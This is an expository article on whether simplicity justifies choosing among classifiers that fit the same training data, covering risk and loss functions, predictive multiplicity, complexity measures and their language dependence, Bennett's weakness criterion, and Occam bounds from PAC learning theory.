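# Simplicity as a criterion for choosing between classifiers, and the objection that "better" depends on a utility function

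## Classifiers that fit the same data and disagree about new cases

Classification is the task of sorting objects into a fixed set of categories: emails into spam and not spam, loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not. A classifier is a rule that does the sorting for every possible object, including objects that nobody has met yet. In supervised learning, a large branch of machine learning, a learning method takes a finite list of objects with their correct labels and returns a classifier. The list hardly ever settles which one. Many rules can reproduce every label on it and still disagree about the next object, and philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether the simplicity of a rule is a good reason to choose it. (The preference for simplicity usually goes by the name of Occam's razor.)

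### Objects, labels and risk

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) introduces the subject with the example of a conservation project that wants to count the European seabass passing through a narrow strait in a coastal river. An underwater camera photographs everything that moves. To sort the pictures, the team picks two features that software can compute, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness of the picture, and scales both to run from 0 to 1, so that each picture becomes a point in a square. The team then labels several days' worth of pictures by hand, 1 for seabass and 0 for anything else, and feeds this training data to a learning algorithm. The algorithm returns a classifier, which assigns 1 to points inside some region of the square and 0 to points outside it.

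How good is the classifier? The standard answer needs a loss function, which is a number for the cost of giving one label when another is correct. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which charges 1 for any wrong label and nothing for a right one. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, then define the risk of a classifier *h* as its average loss over the distribution from which the objects come:

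R(*h*) = E[ loss(*h*(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an object, *y* is its correct label, and E is the average over a probability distribution P of object-label pairs. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability that *h* mislabels the next object.

P covers the labels as well as the objects because the same object can appear with different labels. For example, people who sort email by hand sometimes mark a genuine message as spam. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even the best possible classifier will disagree with a tenth of the labels.

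Nobody can calculate the risk directly, since nobody knows P. What a learner can calculate is the training error, the average loss on the training data, and the hope is that a low training error goes with good generalisation, meaning that the classifier also does well on objects outside the training data. (Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use "generalisation" more narrowly, for a small gap between training error and risk. In their sense a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time on the training data and 40% of the time everywhere else generalises very well.)

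The theory makes no assumption about the shape of P, but it assumes that the training data and the new objects are independent draws from the same P. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits collected from many writers. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that it fails badly in drug discovery, because testing a compound is expensive and chemists choose by hand which ones to test. The labeled compounds are therefore not a representative sample of the unlabeled ones.

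### Counting the classifiers that fit

If each object has *n* attributes, each either present or absent, there are 2^n possible objects. A classifier assigns 0 or 1 to each object, so there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers. With three attributes, there are 8 objects and 256 classifiers. With forty attributes, or only five bytes per object, there are about a trillion objects and roughly two to the trillionth power classifiers, as Eliezer Yudkowsky works out in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on how people form concepts.

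The three-attribute case is small enough to examine completely. Call the attributes *a*, *b* and *c*, and write an object as three digits, so that 101 has *a* and *c* but lacks *b*. The training data are five objects:

- 000, 001 and 010, with the label 0
- 100 and 111, with the label 1

To keep things simple, assume no noise: each object has one correct label. Each training example then eliminates half of the classifiers that have survived so far, and five examples take the 256 down to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. These eight all have a training error of zero. There is one for each way of labelling the three objects that the training data leave out, which are 011, 101 and 110. Three of the eight have rules that are easy to state:

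| Classifier | Rule | Label of 011 | Label of 101 | Label of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | if *b* then *c*, otherwise *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | *a*, and *b* equals *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of these disagree on two of the three unseen objects. Taking a vote among all eight does not help either, because on each unseen object four of them give a 1 and four give a 0. (The no-free-lunch theorems turn this stalemate into a general result.)

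Singling out one classifier among 256 takes eight yes-or-no answers. Five labels supply five of them, so the other three have to come from somewhere other than the data. With forty attributes, a million labelled examples would supply less than a millionth of the answers needed. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one classifier to another that fits the training data equally well. Gordon and desJardins trace this use of "bias" to a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, although they widen it to cover anything that influences the choice, including fit to the data. Yudkowsky concludes from the counts that learning "is nearly all inductive bias". That's hard to dispute as a matter of arithmetic, but the counts don't determine which bias a method should have.

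The most common way to build in a bias is to restrict the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers the method can choose from. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example adapted from Mitchell's textbook, in which a learner tries to work out which days are good for tennis. A day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and two possible values each for temperature, humidity and wind. That gives 24 possible days and 16,777,216 possible classifiers. But the learner may consider only templates, which fix some attributes and leave the others open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind". There are only 109 of these, counting one that rejects every day. With forty binary attributes, about 64 examples could be enough to find the right classifier, provided that it is a template and that each example eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. A learner that allows every classifier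 would have to see all of the roughly one trillion possible objects.

The same restriction removes the tie in the three-attribute example. Three binary attributes allow 28 templates (again counting the one that rejects everything), and only one of them, h1, fits the five training examples, so a method that searches only templates would return h1.

That isn't evidence for h1, because it depends on which rules are candidates. A different class consists of the six rules of the form "if one attribute then a second, otherwise the third". Two of them, h2 and "if *c* then *b*, otherwise *a*", fit the same five examples, and h1 isn't in the class at all. If the correct rule is h2, the template learner will never find it, and no one could detect the error from these five examples, since h1 fits them perfectly.

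Some restriction is still unavoidable. Sterkenburg (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains that because the theory makes no assumptions about the distribution, the restrictions have to be placed on the hypothesis class instead. The more modest aim is then to find a classifier whose risk is close to the lowest in the class.

The theory's basic learning rule, empirical risk minimisation, is to pick a classifier with the lowest training error, but several classifiers in a class can tie. If the class contains all 256 classifiers, the rule permits any of the eight that fit the data. Sterkenburg (2026) mentions these ties in a footnote and sets them aside, which is reasonable for his purposes because the guarantees he discusses hold however one breaks the tie. But anyone choosing between h1, h2 and h3 still needs a way to decide.

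### Rival classifiers in real data

Larger datasets have a version of the eight-object puzzle too. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied cases where several models perform about equally well on a prediction problem but give conflicting predictions, which they call predictive multiplicity. They count models as competitors if their error is within a small tolerance of a baseline model's error. For linear classifiers, they could search all the competitors with integer programming, an exact optimisation method, instead of training a few that might not be typical.

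One of their datasets was COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended. According to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), a competing model only 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it on over 17% of the predictions. For 44% of the predictions, the outcome depended on which competing model one chose.

These figures measure something slightly different from the disagreement between h1, h2 and h3. Those three agree on all the training data and disagree only on unseen objects. The COMPAS models all misclassify some people in the data they have, but not the same people, so two models can disagree even about cases where the right answer is already known. The figures also depend on the 1% tolerance, since a looser tolerance can only add more competing models. Still, they show that models with nearly equal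 scores can disagree a lot about individuals.

The broader name for the phenomenon is the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates two things the name tends to cover, which are how many near-optimal models a problem has and how much those models disagree about particular cases. A problem could have thousands of near-optimal models that agree about nearly everyone, and then it would hardly matter which one a bank or a court used. The choice matters more when the models disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the case of an applicant who is refused a loan by one model when an equally accurate model would have approved it. The applicant can fairly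 ask why the bank used the first model, and the bank can't justify that choice by citing the model's accuracy.

### Two questions in the word "better"

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define one classifier as better than another if its risk is smaller. For a fixed distribution and loss function, this definition is hard to dispute. But risk combines the two into a single number, so "better" conflates two separate questions, one about the distribution and one about the loss function.

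Which classifier will make fewer errors depends on which objects turn up and what their correct labels are. The training data can help answer that question, but they can't show which errors matter, because that depends on what people will do with the labels.

In the three-attribute example, suppose that all eight objects are equally common and that h1 labels them all correctly. Then h2 makes two errors, on 011 and 110, and h3 makes two, on 101 and 110. Under the 0-1 loss each has a risk of 2/8, or 0.25, so neither is better than the other, even though they disagree on 011 and 101.

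Suppose the objects are mushrooms and the label 1 means "poisonous". The loss is 10 for calling a poisonous mushroom safe and 1 for throwing away a safe one. h2 makes one error of each kind, so its risk is (1 + 10)/8, or about 1.4. h3 calls two poisonous mushrooms safe, so its risk is 20/8, or 2.5, and h2 is better. But if the label 1 means "safe to eat", h3's two errors only throw away safe mushrooms, and its risk falls to 2/8, or 0.25. h2 still makes one error of each kind, so its risk stays at about 1.4 and h3 is now better, although each classifier gives the same labels and makes the same two errors as before.

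The ranking of the classifiers can also change when the loss function stays the same but the correct labels of the unseen objects are different. If we keep the 0-1 loss and the correct labels are those of h3, then h3 makes no errors, and h1 and h2 make two each.

The simplicity proposal is that, among classifiers that fit the training data equally well, the least complex one is the better choice. The utility objection is that no classifier is better than another until somebody supplies a utility function (a loss function with its sign reversed), and that complexity is not a utility function. Participants in a 2008 forum exchange argued over the two positions, but the proposal mostly concerns which classifier will make fewer errors, while the objection concerns which errors matter, so both could be partly right. Still, someone who defends simplicity as a guide to making fewer errors has already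 adopted a loss function, one that assigns the same loss to every error.

The proposal also needs an explanation. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a physicist who measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights across a rough surface and finds that the points lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve would pass through every point, but the physicist prefers the line and attributes the remaining differences to measurement error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf ask whether anyone can say in what way the line is simpler, and why being simpler should bring it closer to the truth. The first question is already hard to answer for h1, h2 and h3. The rule for h1 looks simplest only because the notation happens to have a letter for the attribute *a*, so the rule can be written as that single letter.

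## How the complexity of a classifier is measured, and what the measure depends on

The most direct way to measure a classifier's complexity is to count symbols. We can write each rule as briefly as possible, using only the attributes and the words "and", "or" and "not", and count the attribute letters. h1 is just *a* and scores 1. h2 becomes "(*b* and *c*) or (not *b* and *a*)", which scores 4. h3 becomes "*a* and ((*b* and *c*) or (not *b* and not *c*))", which is the longest and scores 5.

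Adding one word to the language can reverse this ranking. If the language also has the word "equals", h3 can be written as "*a* and (*b* equals *c*)" and scores 3, while h2 still scores 4.

### Measures for a single classifier

A decision tree is a flowchart that tests one attribute at a time until it reaches a label, and its size is the number of tests it contains. The smallest tree for h1 has one test. The smallest for h2 has three, because it tests *b* and then either *c* or *a*, depending on the result. The smallest for h3 has four.

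Statisticians often count parameters, the numbers in a theory that are estimated from data. On objects made of 0s and 1s, every classifier can be written as a polynomial. Here h1 is *a*, h2 is *a* − *ab* + *bc*, and h3 is *a* − *ab* − *ac* + 2*abc*. A general polynomial of this kind has eight coefficients, of which one is nonzero in h1, three in h2 and four in h3.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a classifier down in a given language. In one language for decision trees, a single bit marks each point in the tree as a test or a label, a test takes two more bits to name its attribute, and a label takes one more bit. In this language h1 takes 7 bits, h2 takes 17 and h3 takes 22. A plain list of the eight labels takes only 8 bits for any of the 256 classifiers, so the tree language is wasteful for h2 and h3. A better language uses one bit to choose between a tree and a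 list. h1 then takes 8 bits, and h2 and h3 take 9 each.

| Measure | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute letters, with "and", "or", "not" | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Attribute letters, with "equals" as well | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tests in the smallest decision tree | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Terms in the polynomial | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bits, trees only | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Bits, tree or list | 8 | 9 | 9 |

(When a rule gets some of the training data wrong, a family of methods called minimum description length adds the bits needed to correct its mistakes. h1, h2 and h3 make no mistakes on the five examples, so only the length of the rule matters here.)

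Kolmogorov complexity replaces these small languages with a general one. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a given universal machine, which is a computer or programming language that can run any program written for any other. A classifier on eight objects can be printed as its labels in order from 000 to 111, which gives 00001111 for h1, 00011101 for h2 and 00001001 for h3. The advantage is that any pattern a program can exploit shortens the description, whether or not a tree or a formula could express it.

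No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object. A shorter program than the best one found might print the same object, and no general method can tell which candidates will ever finish running. The article *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection. A theory that gives a coin an even chance of heads seems about as simple as a theory can be, but it doesn't compress a record of tosses, because nobody can recover the exact sequence from it.

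### VC dimension measures a class

A parameter count describes a family of rules more than a single rule. The philosopher Karl Popper, for example, measured simplicity by how much data it takes to refute a theory. It takes at least three points to refute the claim that two quantities are related by some straight line, and at least four to refute the claim that they are related by some parabola. But this measure cannot compare one particular line with one particular parabola, since a single point can refute either.

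VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is explicitly a measure of a class of classifiers. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, describe it loosely as the largest number of points that the members of the class can classify in every possible way.

The class of six rules *a*, *b*, *c* and their negations has VC dimension 2. On the objects 000 and 100, the rule *a* gives the labels 0 and 1, "not *a*" gives 1 and 0, *b* gives 0 and 0, and "not *b*" gives 1 and 1. Those are all four possible labellings, so the VC dimension is at least 2. It can't be 3, because three objects have eight possible labellings and the class has only six rules. The class of all 256 classifiers can label all eight objects in every way, so its VC dimension is 8.

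h1 belongs to both classes. It makes no sense to ask for the VC dimension of h1 until someone says which class a learner took it from, and a class containing h1 alone would have VC dimension 0. Harman and Kulkarni (2003), in *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, point to the same feature in curves. A quadratic whose first coefficient is zero is a straight line, but it counts as a member of a richer class if someone writes it as a quadratic.

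For linear models, VC dimension simply equals the number of parameters, as Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues note. The two can also come apart completely. Harman and Kulkarni give the example of the curves *a* sin(*bx*) + *c*, which have only three parameters. However many data points there are, some curve of this form will almost always pass through all of them, because its frequency can be as high as necessary. The VC dimension of the class is infinite, so a method that counted parameters would always prefer these curves to polynomials with four parameters, which Harman and Kulkarni say isn't rational in general. (Why the richness of a class matters for errors on new objects is a question for learning theory.)

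### A recoding that makes h2 the simplest rule

h1 comes first in every row of the table above, and all but two rows put h1, h2 and h3 in the same order. But every row uses the same three attributes, so this agreement doesn't show that h1 would still be simpler if the attributes were different.

The same objects can instead be described with new attributes *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. The attribute *b′* is the same as *b*. When *b* is 0, *a′* is *a* and *c′* is *c*. When *b* is 1, the two are swapped, so *a′* is *c* and *c′* is *a*. No information is lost, because repeating the swap restores the original description.

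The attribute *a′* equals *c* if *b* is 1 and *a* otherwise, which is the rule for h2, so h2 is one letter long in the new language. The rule for h1 is now "if *b′* then *c′*, otherwise *a′*", which gives it all the scores h2 had before, namely four letters, three tests and three terms. The form and scores of h3 don't change.

The recoding only swaps the names of two objects, 011 and 110. Neither is in the training data, so the five training examples are the same in both languages, and a learner cannot tell from them which language it is using. A learner that picks the shortest rule will answer "the first digit" in either case, but that answer means h1 in one language and h2 in the other.

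Nelson Goodman made this point with emeralds in his "new riddle of induction". An object is "grue" if it is first observed before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is first observed after *t* and is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue", since the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if first observed before *t* and bleen if first observed after, so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. The attribute *b* in the recoding above has the same role as *t* here.

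Webb (1996), in *Other Theoretical Objections to the Occam Thesis*, summarises a general objection to simplicity as a criterion, made by the philosopher Mario Bunge. The complexity of a classifier depends entirely on the language used to encode it, and it seems indefensible that the acceptability of a theory should depend on the choice of language. Even if the world is simple, there's no reason its simplicity should match brevity in an arbitrary language.

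Webb also compares the rules "age from 20 to 40" and "age from 20 to 30, or from 30 to 40". They have different lengths but pick out the same people, so one can't be more accurate than the other. This example is weaker than Bunge's argument, because measuring a classifier by its shortest formulation, as Kolmogorov complexity does, gives both rules the same score. Using the shortest formulation doesn't help with h1 and h2, which are different classifiers whose order of complexity still reverses when the language changes.

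Recoding doesn't change a class's VC dimension, because renaming the objects doesn't change how many of them the class can label in every way. But the six rules made from single attributes and their negations now form a different class, which also has VC dimension 2 and contains h2 instead of h1. Since the two classes have the same VC dimension, the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

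### The invariance theorem

The usual reply is that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the language very much. Suppose U and V are two universal machines, and write K_U(*x*) for the complexity of an object *x* on U. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant *c*, which depends on U and V but not on *x*, such that

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*

Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter that makes it behave like V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for *x* gives a U-program for *x*. So K_U(*x*) exceeds K_V(*x*) by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some enthusiasts have claimed that this result solves the problem of measuring simplicity.

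The theorem doesn't solve the problem for h1, h2 and h3. Given any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that prints 00001001, the labels of h3, when its program is the single digit 0. If a program starts with 1, V skips that digit and runs the rest as U would. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front. On V, the complexity of h3 is 1 bit, and the complexity of every other classifier is one bit higher than on U. This makes h3 the simplest of the 256, assuming that U needs at least one bit to print anything. If the complexity of h3 on U is 20 bits, the constant is 19 and the theorem still holds.

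V is contrived, but ordinary languages have the same problem. The theorem guarantees that two machines will rank two classifiers in the same order only if the classifiers' complexities differ by more than 2*c*. In the code that allows either a tree or a list, the 256 classifiers take between 3 and 9 bits, so no two differ by more than 6 bits. An interpreter from one ordinary programming language to another is far longer than that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of any pair in the example.

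The guarantee is more useful on larger problems. With forty attributes, a list of the labels takes about a trillion bits, so under any reasonable language, a classifier with a rule of a few hundred bits is simpler than one with no pattern at all. But few people need the theorem to make that comparison. The rules that a scientist or a learning algorithm would seriously consider are usually all short. Even with forty attributes, "*a*" and "if *b* then *c*, otherwise *a*" differ by a few dozen bits at most, and the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler.

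### Natural properties and languages chosen in advance

A more philosophical reply is that only some properties are natural, and that a measure of simplicity should use a language of those properties, which would include "green" but not "grue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws roughly this lesson from Goodman, that anyone can find uniformity anywhere if all properties count, so there must be a principled restriction on which ones do. Stipulating a language wouldn't be enough, because that wouldn't explain why theories that are shorter in that language tend to be simpler in themselves.

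This reply deals with "grue" fairly well, but it's less clear that it deals with h1 and h2. Suppose the objects are photographs of cars. The attribute *a* is 1 if the indicator light on the left of the photograph is on, *c* is 1 if the one on the right is on, and *b* is 1 if the photograph shows the front of the car. The left of the photograph is the car's own left if the photograph shows the back of the car, and the car's right if it shows the front. So *a′*, which looked artificial in the recoding, means that the car's own left indicator is on.

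Both languages are natural here, so a list of natural properties would include both *a* and *a′*, and h1 and h2 would tie at one letter each. Choosing between them requires knowing where the labels came from. If the labels record which cars are about to turn left, h2 is the better guess, and if they record which photographs have an orange light in the left half, h1 is.

Harman and Kulkarni consider a more modest fix, which is to restrict the notation. If people are free to define new symbols, any rule can be written as a single symbol, so a preference for short rules could count every rule as equally simple. Choosing the notation before looking at the data stops people from inventing a one-letter name for whichever rule they already favour. It is also enough for some of learning theory's error bounds, which hold for any language chosen in advance.

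But the notation can't stay the same forever. In Harman and Kulkarni's example, a language limited to polynomials would need an infinitely long expression for a sine curve, and scientists were right to add sines and cosines. Each addition changes which rules are short. Also, if two people choose different languages in advance, one with *a* and the other with *a′*, they pick different classifiers even though both follow the policy correctly.

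### Counting every program instead of the shortest

Kolmogorov complexity ignores every program but the shortest. Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues that a function is also simple if a large number of fairly short programs compute it. He proposes to measure the complexity of a function *f* as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

where the sum runs over all programs *p* that compute *f*. Two programs of 17 bits then count for as much as one program of 16 bits. If a single 4-bit program predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs predict 1, Kolmogorov complexity favours 0. The weighted count favours 1, since 3/32 is more than 1/16.

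The motivation is that some choices in a program are arbitrary. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin somewhere, such as the centre of the room or a corner, and specifying that choice makes the program longer. But an equally short program exists for every other choice, so Soares thinks the extra length shouldn't count as complexity. In the language of decision trees, h3 has two smallest trees because the tests of *b* and *c* can come in either order, while h2 has only one. Counting both trees lowers the score of h3 from 22 bits to 21, if we ignore the small contribution of longer trees.

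Specialists told Soares that the idea wasn't new, and several readers added that his measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. He accepted this in a later note but replied that a 10-bit difference can still change a probability by a factor of about a thousand. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, thinks the readers' claim is probably false in general. The theorem they relied on applies to finite strings, and its proof requires a procedure that can check what a program outputs. No procedure can check that a program computes a given function on infinitely many inputs. For classifiers on a finite set of objects, such as the three-attribute ones, the list of labels is a finite string, so the two measures do differ by at most a constant.

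Counting programs doesn't remove the dependence on language either, and it may make it worse. Lang gives an argument, which he credits to Cole Wyeth, about the probabilities that the count assigns to hypotheses about how an infinite sequence arises. On a suitably chosen second universal machine, a hypothesis that was already improbable can become less probable by an unlimited factor. The corresponding probabilities based on Kolmogorov complexity change by at most a constant factor, and Lang concludes that they are probably the better basis for further theory. (Using either set of probabilities as a prior raises questions of its own.)

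### Weakness instead of brevity

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, replaces brevity with weakness as the criterion for choosing a hypothesis. His formalism starts with a vocabulary of facts, each true in some states of the world and false in others. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true at once. The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, so the extension of "it is a crab" includes "it is a crab and it is blue". The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, and its description length is the number of facts in it.

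Short statements often, but not always, have large extensions. Bennett constructs a vocabulary with six complete descriptions of the world and a task that two statements solve equally well. One statement contains the single fact *z*, which appears in two of the six descriptions. The other contains *j* and *k*, which appear together in four. Someone choosing the shorter statement would pick *z*, while someone choosing the weaker one would pick *j* and *k*.

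Bennett then proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits gives the best chance of generalising, because a hypothesis that rules out less is compatible with more of the tasks that might turn up. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, and he acknowledges that another measure may do better on selected tasks. Weakness also wouldn't obviously help in choosing between h1, h2 and h3. Each permits exactly eight of the sixteen possible object-label pairs, so they are equally weak. Weakness is more useful for choosing between rules that leave some cases open.

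Bennett tested the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem consisted of sixteen 8-bit strings, with four bits of input followed by four of output. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string, and the task was to restore it. The program then drew between 4 and 14 of the sixteen strings as examples and found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them. A hypothesis counted as generalising if it reproduced all sixteen strings exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

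| Operation | Examples | Weakest generalised | Shortest generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett's main result is that the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from the rows with six examples, where the evidence is least convincing. The factor of 5 compares 5% with 1%, and with at most 256 trials, 1% is two or three successes. The factor of 1.1 compares 11% with 10%, each with a margin of error of almost four points. The rows with fourteen examples are much more convincing because the gaps are far larger than the margins of error. They show that the shortest hypothesis in one language did badly on two small arithmetic problems, but not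 that it would do badly in other languages. Two arithmetic problems also aren't a test of a theorem about all tasks being equally likely.

A second paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024), describes the same result as a "110 - 500% improvement". That overstates it, because a rate that is 110% of another is only a 10% improvement.

The second paper's main claim is that complexity is an artefact of abstraction, where an abstraction layer is a limited vocabulary for describing the world. If the vocabulary had no limit, so that every set of states counted as a fact, any statement would hold in exactly the same states as some single fact, and every behaviour would have a description of length 1. Harman and Kulkarni similarly remark that one symbol can stand for any rule.

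Bennett argues that simpler hypotheses often seem to generalise better because of confounding. People who end up in an ambulance are more likely to die, but only because serious injuries cause both. Similarly, he argues, weakness causes generalisation, and simplicity correlates with weakness when a vocabulary has short expressions for weak statements. He suggests that engineers and natural selection both tend to produce such vocabularies, because versatile concepts are useful and space is limited. This would explain why brevity works in languages people use and fails in contrived ones. The explanation is plausible, but he argues for it only briefly and offers no measurements of real vocabularies.

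Weakness also seems to depend on form more than Bennett allows. "It is a crab" and "it is a crab and an animal" hold in exactly the same states. But by his definition the first has a larger extension, because every statement that contains both facts also contains the first, while the first statement itself contains only one. His proof that all behaviours can be equally simple treats statements that hold in the same states as having the same extension, which contradicts his definition. The point about one-symbol descriptions still holds, but the claim that weakness depends only on function needs a different definition.

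Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to “Is Complexity An Illusion?”*, objects that the formalism can't express a very easy classification task: answering "red" when the input is red and "blue" when it is blue. He encodes the task with four facts, two for the inputs and two for the labels. That gives sixteen possible policies (Bennett's word for the hypotheses that guide behaviour), and he shows by a proof and a computer search that none of them is correct. He doesn't dispute that complexity is relative to a vocabulary, and he finds that idea exciting.

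A policy in Bennett's sense is a single set of facts, and every correct output has to contain all of them. The two correct outputs here, red with "red" and blue with "blue", have no fact in common, so the only policy they both contain is the empty one, which also permits every wrong answer. The same problem would affect any rule that gives different labels under different conditions, if the vocabulary has a separate fact for each label. Bennett's arithmetic experiment seems to have avoided this by allowing any expression in propositional logic, so that a hypothesis could state a condition. Simmons suggests that a policy could instead be a set of statements, one for each label, and thinks Bennett's definition of inference would need almost no change to allow it.

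## What learning theory proves about simple classifiers and simple classes

A rule's length depends on the language, but once the language is fixed, a theorem connects that length with the rule's errors on new objects. The theorem is part of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. In this framework, a class of rules is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will probably return a rule with a low risk. In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved that a class is learnable if there is a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data.

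### The Occam bound

The proof assumes that the labels have no noise and that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as later objects. Call a classifier bad if its risk is more than a chosen error level ε. A bad classifier labels a random object correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all *m* examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). For example, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of labeling 100 examples without a mistake.

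That would be enough if the learner had picked one classifier before seeing the data. But a learner looks at many classifiers and keeps one that fits, and if there are enough bad ones, some of them will fit by luck. The union bound limits how often this happens: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. In a class of N classifiers, the probability that any bad one fits all the examples is at most N e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

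ε = (ln N + ln 1/δ) / *m*

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits all *m* examples has a risk of at most this ε.

With forty binary attributes, there are about 12 quintillion templates (rules that fix some attributes and leave the others open), but the formula uses the logarithm of N, which is only about 44. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, any template that fits them has a risk of at most 4.7%. For the class of all classifiers on forty attributes, the logarithm is about 760 billion, and the formula gives no useful limit.

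A more flexible version gives each classifier *h* a weight w(*h*) before anyone looks at the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. Each classifier then gets its own error level, set so that if its risk is above that level, its chance of fitting by luck is at most w(*h*)δ. These chances add up to at most δ over the whole class. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* that fits the data satisfies

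R(*h*) ≤ (ln 1/w(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / *m*

Equal weights of 1/N give back the first formula. To favour short rules, we can set w(*h*) to 2^(−L), where L is the description length of *h* in bits. These weights sum to at most 1 as long as no rule's code is the beginning of another rule's code. With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Length of the rule | Limit on risk, 1,000 examples | Limit on risk, 10,000 examples |
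|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 70% | 7.0% |

A limit of 70% is useless, because someone who tosses a coin for every label is wrong only half the time.

The table shows that the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for longer rules, but a longer rule can still be more accurate than a shorter one. For example, a 1,000-bit rule that fits all 1,000 examples might have a risk of zero, while a 100-bit rule that also fits them is wrong 5% of the time.

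Finding the shortest rule that fits is often impractical. For some classes the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large instances in a reasonable time. Blumer and colleagues therefore settled for fairly short rules. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) takes its definition of an Occam algorithm from them. When a correct rule of ℓ bits labels *m* examples, the algorithm returns, in a reasonable time, a rule that fits the examples and has at most ℓ^c *m*^α bits, where *c* ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

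The condition on α makes the rule grow more slowly than the data. Suppose ℓ is 20, *c* is 1 and α is 1/2. With 1,000 examples, the algorithm may return a rule of up to about 630 bits, and the limit on its risk is about 44%. With 100,000 examples, the rule may have up to 6,300 bits, but the limit falls to 4.4%. A method that memorised the labels would need at least one bit per example, so its limit would never fall below about 69%.

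### Giving the short codes to other rules

The proof doesn't require the rules with large weights to be simple. Suppose one rule has a code of 100 bits and another has a code of 1,000 bits, and someone swaps the two codes before looking at the data. The weights still sum to at most 1, so the proof still works, but now the limit is 7.2% for the second rule and 70% for the first. Replacing the attribute *a* with *a′*, the recoding that made h2 the simplest rule, swaps the codes of h1 and h2 in the same way.

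People who disagree about the language can average each rule's weights in two languages. The average is at least half the rule's weight in either language, so it adds at most one bit to the rule's length. For a rule with 100 bits in one of the languages, the limit rises from 7.2% to at most 7.3%. Averaging avoids the choice between *a* and *a′* and barely changes the limit, although it leaves h1 and h2 tied. Averaging over a thousand languages would add at most about ten bits to each rule.

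The language must be chosen before the data are seen. If someone gave a one-bit code to a rule that fits after seeing the data, the formula would put the rule's risk below 0.4%. That figure would mean nothing, because a large enough class always contains a rule that fits.

According to Sterkenburg's 2026 paper, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David first present a bound of this kind in their standard textbook as a formal justification of Occam's razor. They then concede that no hypothesis inherently generalises better than another, and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the data. Judea Pearl made a similar point in 1978, before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem. According to Sterkenburg's 2024 paper, Pearl noted that any other set of the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

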